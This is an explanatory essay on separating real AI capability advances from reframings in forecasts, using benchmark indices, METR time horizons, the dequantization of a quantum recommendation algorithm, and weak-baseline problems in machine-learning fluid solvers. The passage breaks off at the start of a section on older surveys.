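# How to tell genuine AI capability advances from reframings when forecasting progress

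## What counts as an advance, a reframing and a discontinuity

Researchers and companies often announce new computing methods as breaks with the past, and anyone who forecasts AI progress has to decide how much of each announcement to believe. A quantum algorithm for recommending products looked exponentially faster than anything an ordinary computer could run, until Ewin Tang found an algorithm for ordinary computers in 2018 that closed the exponential gap. Claims about AI weather forecasting held up better. When weather centres ran the comparison themselves, models that learn from decades of past weather still beat physics-based forecasts on most standard scores.

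A capability advance is a gain that remains when the older method gets the same information, resources and care. A reframing is a result that its makers present as a new capability although the gain comes from changed assumptions, a weak comparison, extra resources or a different measure. The baseline is the existing method that the new one is compared with, and a strong baseline is the best one available, properly tuned. Where a gain came from is a separate question from whether it departs from the past trend. A discontinuity is a jump above the previous trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump.

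OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a convenient example. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one capability scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They put GPT-5 at 2.65 and o1, an OpenAI model from eight months earlier, at 2.28. Take the whole difference of 0.37 as a real gain. It is also almost exactly what eight months at 0.55 a year would give, so a forecaster who had already drawn the line had no reason to move it. (Both models helped to set the line, which makes the match a little less impressive.)

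If GPT-5 had scored 3.20, it would have been one year ahead of the trend line. That would have been a discontinuity of one year, but a trend break only if later models then improved at a different rate. A trend can also break without a discontinuity. If GPT-5 had scored its actual 2.65 and later models had gained 1.1 units a year, no single release would have looked remarkable, but after two years the best models would have been two years ahead of the old line.

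Reframings can still be useful. Suppose a company connects a new language model to a search engine and its answers improve. If an older model would do just as well with the same search engine, the new model has no new capability, but customers still get better answers. Extrapolating the gain would be a mistake, because the company can add a search engine only once. The older model may also have been more capable all along than its test scores suggested.

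### Four sources of apparent gain, and five checks

Hidden assumptions give the new method something the old one lacked. The quantum algorithm that Tang's classical algorithm rivaled relied on a data structure from which it could quickly load a customer's preferences as a quantum state. The fair classical counterpart is sample-and-query access, the ability to read any entry of a vector, learn the vector's length, and draw an index with probability proportional to the square of its entry. For the vector (3, 4), the length is 5, and a draw returns the first index with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. Dequantization means finding a classical algorithm that, given comparable access to the data, matches a quantum one up to a polynomial factor. The check for hidden assumptions is to list everything each method receives and then give both the same things.

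Even with identical inputs, a comparison can mislead if the baseline is weak. A team may spend months tuning its own method and then run a competing method at default settings. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper on claims of "state-of-the-art" results, cites Bouthillier and colleagues, who found that variation from data sampling and the choice of training settings was often about as large as the improvements that papers reported. A two-point gain over an untuned baseline may therefore vanish once someone tunes the baseline. Checking this means tuning the strongest existing method as carefully as the new one.

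Unequal resources are harder to see, because compute, data and design tend to improve together. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and design. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a training budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations, newer data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. These figures are compute-equivalent gains, meaning the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the old method to match the new one. The budget was tiny by the standards of commercial models, and the split may differ at larger scale. Better data is a kind of progress too, but crediting the recipe with the whole difference between the 2019 and 2025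 packages would overstate its contribution several times over. A fair comparison equalises the resources, or at least estimates the effect of the difference.

The last source is a misleading measure. A model that does one point worse than its rival on nine tasks and twenty points better on the tenth leads by 1.1 points on average, and its makers can truthfully report the top score. Oh checked for this problem on ten public leaderboards, comparing up to 20 of the top models on each in pairs. Oh tested whether the gap in averages was more than trivial relative to the variation between tasks, whether the leader won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would still lead if any fifth of them were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one of these tests. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, but they are fairly lenient. To check a measure, a forecaster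 can look first at the results for each task, then at whether the tasks have much to do with the ability being forecast.

A claim can pass all four checks and still not change a forecast, as in the GPT-5 example. The fifth check is therefore to compare the gain with past progress and see whether the trend changed. A jump and a change of slope can occur together. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds both on three of four measures for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

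### Three yardsticks

Setting a gain against the record requires a unit, and three are in wide use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the scale of Ho and colleagues in the version that Epoch AI keeps up to date. It addresses the short life of benchmarks. A hard test cannot separate two weak models that both score zero, and an easy one cannot separate two strong models that both get everything right. Ho and colleagues borrowed a remedy from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, and assumed that

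score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is a slope for that benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With a slope of 1, a model exactly level with a benchmark scores 50%, a model one unit above it 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores, which in the original paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took several benchmarks link the easy tests to the hard ones. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

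The ECI gives each model a single number, so it leaves out specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and a model that is strong in only one narrow area can get a low ECI. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, which inflates the index. A more serious problem for measuring trends is that the gaps between scores depend on the S-curve the index assumes. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so that a step from 100 to 110 equals one from 140 to 150, but a different curve could stretch some of the gaps while keeping the models in much the same order. The ECI is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring rates of progress.

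The time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, counted as the time a skilled human would need. The evaluation group METR devised it to put many years of progress on one scale. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gives examples of the tasks. Guessing which of a few files holds a password takes a person seconds, writing a short script to process a small data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it takes an engineer about eight hours.

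The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that people who need one, two and four hours yield a two-hour task. For some tasks it has only estimates. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(b × (log h − log t)),

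where t is the human time for the task, b sets the steepness, and h is the horizon. When t equals h the probability is one half. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. Nor does it make every two-hour task a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

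Most paid work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a program can score. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for computer work that depends on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter. In the same note, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and warned against treating a 10% or 20% improvement on the previous record as meaningful. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Long tasks are also scarce. By May 2026, METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its existing tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities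 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, used harder ones.

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text, so it requires no exam. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to make it solve problems and follow instructions. The loss is the average of −ln p over a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 2 and 4, so log-perplexity and loss are the same quantity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed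 the loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common measure for AI developers, and published figures for OpenAI's own models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, say these figures cover 13 models, all measured on one fixed sample of the company's code.

Loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Someone who tracked only loss would have seen little progress at OpenAI in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies split text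 into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their results hard to compare. Comparisons within one family of models are sounder, provided the test text and tokenization stay the same.

### Who needs the judgement, and what each error costs

A forecaster who is too credulous will wrongly shorten timelines. The damage can be large because small differences in assumed growth compound. In its January note, METR gives the example of the AI Futures timelines model, where changing the one parameter that governs how quickly growth in the time horizon speeds up can move the arrival of the first AI that automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Mistaking a one-off jump for a lasting acceleration moves the date towards the early end of that range. People then change careers, budgets and laws to meet a false deadline, and take the next warning less seriously.

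A safety team that underestimates AI progress plans its tests and safeguards for weaker models, so they aren't ready when a stronger one arrives. Being cautious about trends doesn't prevent this. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn through the data in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have been slightly too low for the following year.

Evaluators and AI companies face both errors at once. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible readings. These errors would matter even more under Pachocki's proposal, in which companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their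 models well enough. A quirk in the measure could halt harmless work, and a limit on loss alone would have missed the step from GPT-4o to o3.

Forecasters usually guard against excitement by applying a discount, which reduces a claimed gain before it changes a forecast. If the discount is too steep, they will dismiss real advances instead of overrating reframings. It also helps to separate belief from action. Suppose that, for a safety team, being caught unprepared would be nine times as bad as preparing for nothing. If p is the probability that an advance is real, preparing is worthwhile when 9p exceeds 1 − p, which means when p is above 10%. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. The ratio of nine is invented, and real ratios are hard to estimate, but the team can reasonably prepare for an advance while still forecasting that it is probably a reframing.

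## Checking the assumptions behind a speedup

*Quantum Recommendation Systems* (Kerenidis and Prakash, 2016) described a quantum algorithm for suggesting products to the customers of a large online company, something like Amazon or Netflix, with about 100 million users and a million products. The users' tastes form a preference matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each product. An entry is 1 if the user would like the product and 0 otherwise. The matrix has 10^14 entries, and the company knows only some of them.

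The problem is manageable because tastes overlap. If users fall into a small number of types, each row is roughly a mixture of a few patterns. A matrix whose rows are all mixtures of k patterns has rank at most k, and Preskill (2018), in *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond*, gave 100 as a plausible rank at this scale. Writing down 100 patterns and each user's mixture of them takes about 10^10 numbers, ten thousand times fewer than the full table. Low rank doesn't guarantee good recommendations. Users of the same type might agree about everything they find dull but share no favourites, so Kerenidis and Prakash also assumed some agreement on favourites.

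Existing classical algorithms (those for ordinary computers) reconstructed the matrix. They found the main patterns in advance, which takes time polynomial in the numbers of users and products, and then needed roughly nk steps for each recommendation, where n is the number of products. Here that is 10^8 steps. Kerenidis and Prakash saw that the company needs only one product that the user will probably like, not the user's whole reconstructed row. Drawing a product at random from the row, with probability proportional to the square of its entry, is good enough, because products with large entries come up often.

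Quantum computers are well suited to this kind of draw. A quantum state can represent a vector x, and measuring the state gives the index i with probability x_i²/‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The algorithm loads the user's known preferences as a quantum state, uses phase estimation to project the state onto the main patterns, and measures the result. Its running time is polynomial in k and in the logarithm of mn, where m is the number of users. The base-2 logarithm of 10^14 is only about 47, so for a small rank the algorithm looked exponentially faster than any classical one.

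Turning an arbitrary list of n numbers into a quantum state takes at least about √n steps, even on a quantum computer, which would have eliminated the exponential speedup. To load the preferences faster, Kerenidis and Prakash stored each row in a binary tree. Each leaf holds the square of an entry, along with its sign, and each node above holds the sum of the two below it. The tree for (3, 4) has leaves of 9 and 16 and a top of 25, the squared length. A new rating changes only one leaf and the nodes above it, so the company can update the tree as data comes in.

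Critics had complained that quantum machine-learning algorithms often started from a ready-made quantum state, or returned a quantum state from which nobody could read the full answer. Kerenidis and Prakash's algorithm took in ordinary data and returned a product. They correctly observed that the tree would not change how long the older methods took to reconstruct the matrix. But their own algorithm sampled from the matrix without reconstructing it, so they were comparing quantum sampling with classical reconstruction. They believed that a classical computer could not find good products any faster than it could reconstruct the whole matrix.

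### How a failed proof became an algorithm

Preskill remarked in January 2018 that nobody had a convincing argument against a fast classical method. By then Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had already asked an undergraduate, Ewin Tang, to look for one. In *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*, Aaronson recalls asking Tang to prove that any classical algorithm must read a number of entries polynomial in m and n. The claim seemed obvious to him because the quantum algorithm relied on phase estimation, which Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers also uses.

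Tang tried for about a year. According to the Quanta article *Major Quantum Computing Advance Made Obsolete by Teenager*, Tang came to suspect that a fast classical algorithm existed, but hesitated because Aaronson thought otherwise. In June 2018 Tang explained the finished algorithm to specialists in Berkeley, including Kerenidis and Prakash. After four hours of lectures and questions, they agreed that it looked right.

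The main ingredient was a twenty-year-old method for approximating a huge low-rank matrix from a small random sample of it, which Frieze, Kannan and Vempala had introduced in 1998. In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, Tang describes worrying that somebody must already have used this method to make fast recommendations. Apparently nobody had, although Kerenidis was a co-author of a 2002 paper on a similar classical model. In 2017 the experts had good evidence that no fast classical method was known, but much less evidence that anyone had tried to build one using the tree.

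### Tang's algorithm step by step

*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2019) uses the same tree as Kerenidis and Prakash. An ordinary computer can walk down the tree from the top, choosing each branch with probability proportional to its value, so that it reaches each entry with probability proportional to the entry's square. It can also read single entries and the length of the vector, so the tree provides sample-and-query access. Another tree, built from the lengths of the rows, lets the computer sample whole rows.

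The algorithm begins by drawing q rows, each with probability proportional to its squared length. This favours rows with large entries, so the algorithm corrects for the bias by dividing each sampled row by √(qp), where p is the probability of drawing that row. On average, the sampled rows then have the same sums of products between pairs of columns as the full matrix, and those sums determine the main patterns. The number of rows required depends on the accuracy and the rank, but not on the number of users.

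Then it draws q columns. For each one, it picks a sampled row at random and draws an entry from that row, again with probability proportional to the entry's squared size. The entries where the sampled rows and columns intersect form a q × q matrix, which stands in for the large one. This matrix is small enough for a singular value decomposition, the standard method of finding the patterns in a matrix and their strengths. The algorithm discards patterns weaker than a chosen threshold. It then stores the small matrices and the indices of the sampled rows, which together define a low-rank approximation of the whole preference matrix. This avoids writing out the remaining patterns at full size, which would take a million entries each.

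To serve one user, the algorithm has to work out how closely that user's row matches each of the sampled rows. The measure is the inner product, the sum of x_i × y_i over all products i, and computing it directly would mean going through both rows from end to end. Tang estimates it instead. The algorithm draws i with probability x_i²/‖x‖² and outputs y_i‖x‖²/x_i. The average output is

Σ (x_i²/‖x‖²) × (y_i‖x‖²/x_i) = Σ x_i y_i,

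which is exactly the inner product. Take x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2). The algorithm outputs 25/3, or 8.33, with probability 0.36, and 50/4, or 12.5, with probability 0.64. The mean is 3 + 8 = 11, the true value.

A single draw never gives 11, so the algorithm has to average many of them. The standard deviation of the outputs is at most ‖x‖‖y‖; in the example, it is 2 and the limit is about 11.2. With Tang's constants, about 12,600 draws are enough to come within a tenth of ‖x‖‖y‖ with 99% confidence, whether the vectors have a thousand entries or a billion. Ordinary random access would not be enough. If one entry accounts for nearly all of a vector's length, a computer that can only look up entries may have to search most of the list to find it, while drawing entries with probability proportional to their squared size finds it almost at once.

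Multiplying the estimates by the small matrices gives a weight for each sampled row. The user's row in the low-rank approximation is the weighted sum of the sampled rows, and the algorithm has to draw a product from this sum without computing all of it. It does so by rejection sampling, which means drawing from an easier distribution and throwing some of the draws away. The algorithm picks a sampled row with probability proportional to its squared length after weighting, then draws product i from that row. It keeps the draw with probability

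(Σ_j w_j s_ji)² / (q × Σ_j (w_j s_ji)²),

where w_j is the weight of sampled row j and s_ji is that row's entry for product i. Otherwise it starts again.

Suppose there are two sampled rows, (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with weight 1. Their sum is (2, 0), so the algorithm should always recommend the first product. The initial draw gives either product with probability one half. The formula gives 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 for the first product, so the algorithm keeps it, and 0 for the second, so the algorithm tries again. It needs two tries on average, and many more when the rows cancel each other more heavily.

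The running time of the whole procedure grows only with the logarithm of mn, as in the quantum algorithm. Crediting the exponential gain to quantum computing was therefore a reframing, but Kerenidis and Prakash had still made an advance. Their idea of sampling instead of reconstructing led to a classical algorithm exponentially faster than earlier ones, under the same assumptions about the data. Aaronson called the result both a defeat and a victory for quantum algorithms research.

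"Exponentially faster" describes how running time grows with the size of the input, so an exponentially faster algorithm can still be far from practical, as Tang's was. Its guaranteed running time includes a factor of about k^12, where k is the rank. For a rank of 100, that factor is 10^24, even before accounting for accuracy, so reading all 10^14 entries of the matrix would be quicker. Tang also pointed out that the model, like Kerenidis and Prakash's, unrealistically requires the company to know a constant fraction of all preferences.

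However, worst-case guarantees can be very pessimistic. In *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice*, Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019) implemented algorithms of this family and found that they ran better than the guarantees suggested. Performance fell noticeably as the matrix's rank or condition number (the ratio between its strongest and weakest patterns) rose. The researchers concluded that the methods can work well on very large matrices when both are low, but that real datasets are often sparse (mostly zeros) and high in rank.

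### How far the method extends

Tang soon applied the same routines to two other well-known quantum algorithms, and in *Quantum principal component analysis only achieves an exponential speedup...* (2018) traced their apparent exponential advantage to the assumption that the input is easy to load as a quantum state. One algorithm, for principal component analysis, finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. The other, for clustering, measures the distance from a point to the centre of a group. For clustering, the quantum method's running time grows as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and the classical method's grows as 1/ε². Cutting the error to a hundredth of its size therefore makes the quantum method take 100 times as long and the classical one 10,000 times as long, so the quantum method still has a quadratic advantage.

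Two more groups dequantized regression and solving low-rank linear equations before the end of 2018. Chia and co-authors later built a wider framework that covers the quantum singular value transformation, a general technique for deriving many quantum algorithms for linear algebra. In an overview, Tang suggests as a rule of thumb that if a problem effectively has only a few dimensions, a classical algorithm can probably match the quantum one up to a polynomial factor. Most of the work is finding those dimensions, which squared-length sampling does efficiently.

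*A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (2026) extends dequantization to a quantum algorithm for choosing random features, a way of simplifying a machine-learning problem. Earlier methods didn't apply because they needed to sample from a matrix that is a product of other matrices. The new method needs access only to the factors and still runs in polynomial time.

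High-dimensional problems are harder to dequantize. In 2008 Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd found a quantum algorithm for sparse systems of linear equations, which can have a very high rank. Any quantum computation can be rewritten as a problem of this type, so a fast classical method for all such systems would mean that quantum computers are at most polynomially more powerful than ordinary ones, which few theorists expect. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the gap is real. For some other tasks the gap has been proven. One example Tang mentions is drawing an index from the Fourier transform of a vector, for which a classical algorithm needs on the order of n queries even with sample-and-query access.

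Dequantization can also give the classical algorithm too much access to the data. In *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks*, Cotler, Huang and McClean (2021) proved that for some tasks a classical algorithm with sample-and-query access is exponentially faster than any quantum algorithm that receives only copies of the quantum state. Part of the reason is that a query reads an exact entry, even a tiny one, while someone with copies of the state may need an enormous number of measurements to learn the same thing. This objection matters little for a recommendation system, where the company has to store the numbers anyway, but it matters a great deal when the state comes from a physics experiment and nobody has a list of its entries. Tang had expressed a similar reservation in 2018, noting that it isn't clear what a classical algorithm on quantum data would mean.

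### Quantum advantages that survive

*The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the speedup remains, for a range of problems, when quantum and classical algorithms both have the tree. The paper states the number of queries to the data in terms of ρ, whose square is roughly the number of patterns that matter in a matrix. At a fixed accuracy and condition number, quantum algorithms for linear equations need about ρ queries. Classical algorithms had improved from about ρ^6 queries to about ρ^4, partly through Bakshi and Tang's *An Improved Classical Singular Value Transformation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2023). Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that classical algorithms can't go much below ρ^4 in the worst case. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the central result, and the researchers verified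 it.

With 100 patterns that matter, ρ is 10, and the quantum algorithm needs roughly 10 queries where a classical one needs 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The size of the exponent matters in practice. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite an estimate by Babbush and others that a quadratic speedup would probably be too small to be useful on early error-corrected quantum computers, while a quartic one is considerably more promising. So anyone who concluded from the loss of the exponential speedup in 2018 that quantum computers had nothing to offer here would have gone too far. The proof covers only the hardest matrices, for which a classical algorithm can do little better than read most of the entries, and it leaves out the work of building the data structure.

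An exponential advantage can survive if the scarce resource is memory. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) considered data that arrives one random sample at a time, such as film reviews or measurements from a network. In their method, quantum oracle sketching, the quantum computer adjusts its state slightly for each sample, then discards the sample. After enough samples, the adjustments add up to an operation that gives a quantum algorithm access to the data without anyone storing the dataset. For a linear system with N unknowns, a quantum computer whose size is polynomial in log N can solve the task from about N samples, and Zhao and colleagues proved that a classical machine with memory of order N^0.99 can't.

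This proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and the smaller classical machine would still fail if given more computing time. However, the saving is in memory. A classical machine with memory of order N can store the whole dataset, and its running time then grows at about the same rate as the quantum computer's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this larger classical machine may well be faster in practice, since classical hardware performs each operation more quickly. They also prove a saving in samples and time, but only for data that keeps changing and only against classical machines with too little memory.

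Zhao and colleagues ran simulations on film reviews and gene-activity data from single cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical (error-corrected) qubits could match the performance of classical streaming methods that use about 10,000 times as much memory. The classical methods were general-purpose, and methods designed for each dataset might have done better. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the memory saving could extend to recommendation systems. This would restore an exponential quantum advantage on the problem that Tang dequantized, but in memory rather than speed.

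In November 2026, another proof ruled out a large class of exponential speedups. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) used a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a theorem about polynomials. The theorem covers polynomials of degree d whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in the polynomial when that variable flips. The theorem guarantees that some variable has an influence of at least (v/d)^7, where v is the polynomial's variance.

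If a quantum algorithm queries its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this type, with degree at most 2T. A classical algorithm can therefore read the most influential bit of the input, fix its value, and repeat with the remaining bits until the answer hardly varies. It needs at most (4T)^8 ε^−14 δ^−8 queries to approximate the quantum algorithm's probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. This bound is polynomial but huge, at about 7 × 10^34 queries when T = 10 and ε and δ are both 0.1. The computer program Lean has checked the proof, and *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for human readers.

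Some readers took the theorem to mean much more than it does. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, responds to a computer scientist who announced on social media that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about random inputs, where Aaronson and most colleagues had never expected an exponential speedup. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, which exploits a hidden repeating pattern that random inputs almost never have. It also doesn't affect the simulation of physics and chemistry, or problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. In 2022 Yamakawa and Zhandry showed that exponential quantum speedups are possible for some problems of that last kind, even with random inputs.

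### The equal-access test

Someone checking a claimed speedup can start by listing what the new method is given (the data, its format, any work done in advance, and any assumptions about the data) and what it has to produce. Kerenidis and Prakash were open about their tree and their low-rank assumption, so those would have been easy to list. It was easier to miss that their method recommends a single product instead of producing a whole matrix.

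The old method then gets whatever the new one was given and the same task, which may be easier than the original. This usually means designing a new version of the old method, since the version in use was built for other conditions. A quick check with existing software would not have found Tang's algorithm. *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (2025) sets a suitably high standard, under which a quantum model has an advantage only if it does significantly better than any efficient classical learner. It also warns that a fast classical equivalent of a trained quantum model may exist even if there is no practical way to find it.

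If a gap remains, it matters whether anyone has proved that it must. The quartic gap for linear equations has a proof. The gap for sparse systems rests on a widely held belief about quantum computers, and in 2017 the gap for recommendations rested only on the absence of a better classical algorithm. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for proof. Experts wrongly thought a faster classical method for recommendations was impossible, and they can also be wrong in thinking that a faster method exists. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps for some exponent ω, and theorists have been trying to find the lowest possible value of ω since the late 1960s. Many were extremely confident that it was 2, but Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved it to be exactly 9/4 by showing that no method could improve on the one OpenAI had found a few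 weeks earlier.

Much of this carries over to AI models. The list of what a model gets would include search engines and other tools, retrieved documents, examples in its instructions, and the number of attempts it may make. A retrieval index is much like the tree: somebody has organised the data beforehand, so a model with the index will look better than one without it. The remedy is again to give the older model the index, the tools and the extra attempts, although the extra attempts use more compute, which is a separate problem.

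The analogy is weaker when the older model can't use what it receives. Any computer can walk down a binary tree, but a language model never trained to operate a browser may do no better with one. In that case, skill with the browser is part of the new model's capability. Testing both models with and without tools helps to separate the new model's capability from the effect of access to tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model solves 30% of tasks alone and 45% with tools, and the new one solves 35% alone and 70% with tools. An announcement that compares 70% with 30% suggests a gain of 40 points. The gain is 25 points with equal tools and 5 without, so most of the real improvement is in using tools. A tester can also be too generous to the old model. If the retrieval index contains the answers to the test, even a very weak model will catch up. Cotler, Huang and McClean raised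 a similar objection to dequantization, which they argued is sometimes too generous to classical algorithms.

The biggest difference is that Tang proved a theorem that covers every matrix meeting its conditions, while a benchmark tests only a sample of tasks. An old model with the right tools may match a new one on 500 tasks and still fall behind on the next 500, particularly if they are longer or less familiar. A failure to match doesn't settle the question either, because someone may later find better instructions or tools for the old model, and nobody knows how to prove that none exist.

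An equal-access comparison can still limit how large an advantage a forecaster should believe in. *Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "relative dequantization" for a guarantee about how a classical learner performs compared with a quantum one. Such a guarantee puts an upper bound on the quantum advantage even when the classical learner doesn't fully match the quantum one. Similarly, the 25 points in the invented example are roughly the upper limit of the new model's advantage on those tasks with those tools, and that limit will fall if anyone gets better results from the old model.

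## Comparing with the strongest existing method

Equal access doesn't help much if the old method was a poor one. Specialists have often worked on a field's problems for decades before AI researchers arrive, and they may publish their best methods in journals that machine-learning researchers seldom read. Someone checking a claim should therefore look for the strongest existing method, wherever it comes from, and tune it as much as the new one was tuned. The comparison should hold either accuracy or running time equal and include the problems on which the new method lost.

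### Equal accuracy or equal time

Simulating a fluid means solving equations for how its speed and pressure vary over space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network trained on a solver's results can produce an approximate answer much faster. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) proposed two rules for judging whether such a network is an improvement.

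The first rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often time a network against the solver that generated its training data, even though the solver is running at a higher accuracy than the network reaches. The solver could also run faster at a lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim point out that without this rule, a method could appear orders of magnitude faster than itself.

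In an invented example, a solver for a two-dimensional flow takes 10 seconds on a fine grid. A network takes 0.1 seconds but is only as accurate as the solver on a grid four times coarser. The network is 100 times faster than the solver on the fine grid, but the fair comparison is with the solver on the coarse grid. The solver's running time grows with the cube of the resolution, because a coarser grid has fewer cells in both directions and allows longer time steps. On the coarse grid the solver therefore takes 10/4³ seconds, or about 0.16, and the network is only 1.6 times faster. In three dimensions the running time would grow with the fourth power, so a solver that took 10 seconds on the fine grid would take about 0.04 seconds on the coarse one, and the network would be slower.

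The second rule is to use an efficient solver for the equation. One article reported that a network was 12 times faster than two iterative solvers, which approach the answer in repeated steps. But the test problem was small, and a direct solver is usually better for small problems. McGreivy and Hakim tried one, and it was 35 to 500 times faster than the network. Even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest, so McGreivy and Hakim suggest testing several or asking someone who works on that equation.

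They also recommend reporting how many runs a user needs before the network repays the time spent on generating its data and training it:

number of runs = (time for data and training) / (time saved per run).

If producing the data and training the network took ten hours in the invented example, it would take about 3,600 runs to recover that time at the apparent saving of 9.9 seconds per run, but about 640,000 at the real saving of 0.056 seconds. Two further recommendations concern less obvious kinds of unfairness. A network built for a single equation has an advantage over a general-purpose software package, which gives up speed to handle many equations. And researchers who run the network on a graphics processor and the solver on an ordinary processor should explain why that is reasonable.

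McGreivy and Hakim then looked for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method. They found 82, and 76 of them reported that machine learning beat the standard method. By their assessment, 60 of those 76 (79%) broke at least one of the two rules, and 14 had a strong baseline. They were unsure about the other two. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains.

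They also repeated ten of the weak comparisons with better solvers. In seven, the better solver beat the network. One network that its makers had described as 24 times faster was 10 times slower. In the other three, the network kept some of its advantage. The most cited of these networks, the Fourier neural operator, had a reported speedup of up to 1,000-fold. Against the better solver, it was about seven times faster, with the network running on a graphics processor and the solver on a laptop.

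A claim tested against a weak baseline is therefore unsupported, but it may still be true. Until somebody runs a better comparison, a forecaster should treat the size of the gain as unknown. McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate of how often such claims fail.

Failures are harder to check because researchers rarely report them. McGreivy and Hakim tested this with physics-informed neural networks, which are popular but known to be slower than standard solvers on ordinary simulation problems. Only 8% of a random sample of 60 articles about these networks compared their speed with standard solvers in the abstract, while 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard solvers did so. This is strong evidence that researchers mention speed when the result is good and leave it out when it isn't.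 A reader can look for the same pattern within a single article, such as one that gives running times for only three of the five equations it covers.

### Earlier surveys of search, recommendation and pruning

Three older surveys found similar problems elsewhere in machine learning. The methods they tested are long out of date, but each survey shows a different way weak baselines can spread.

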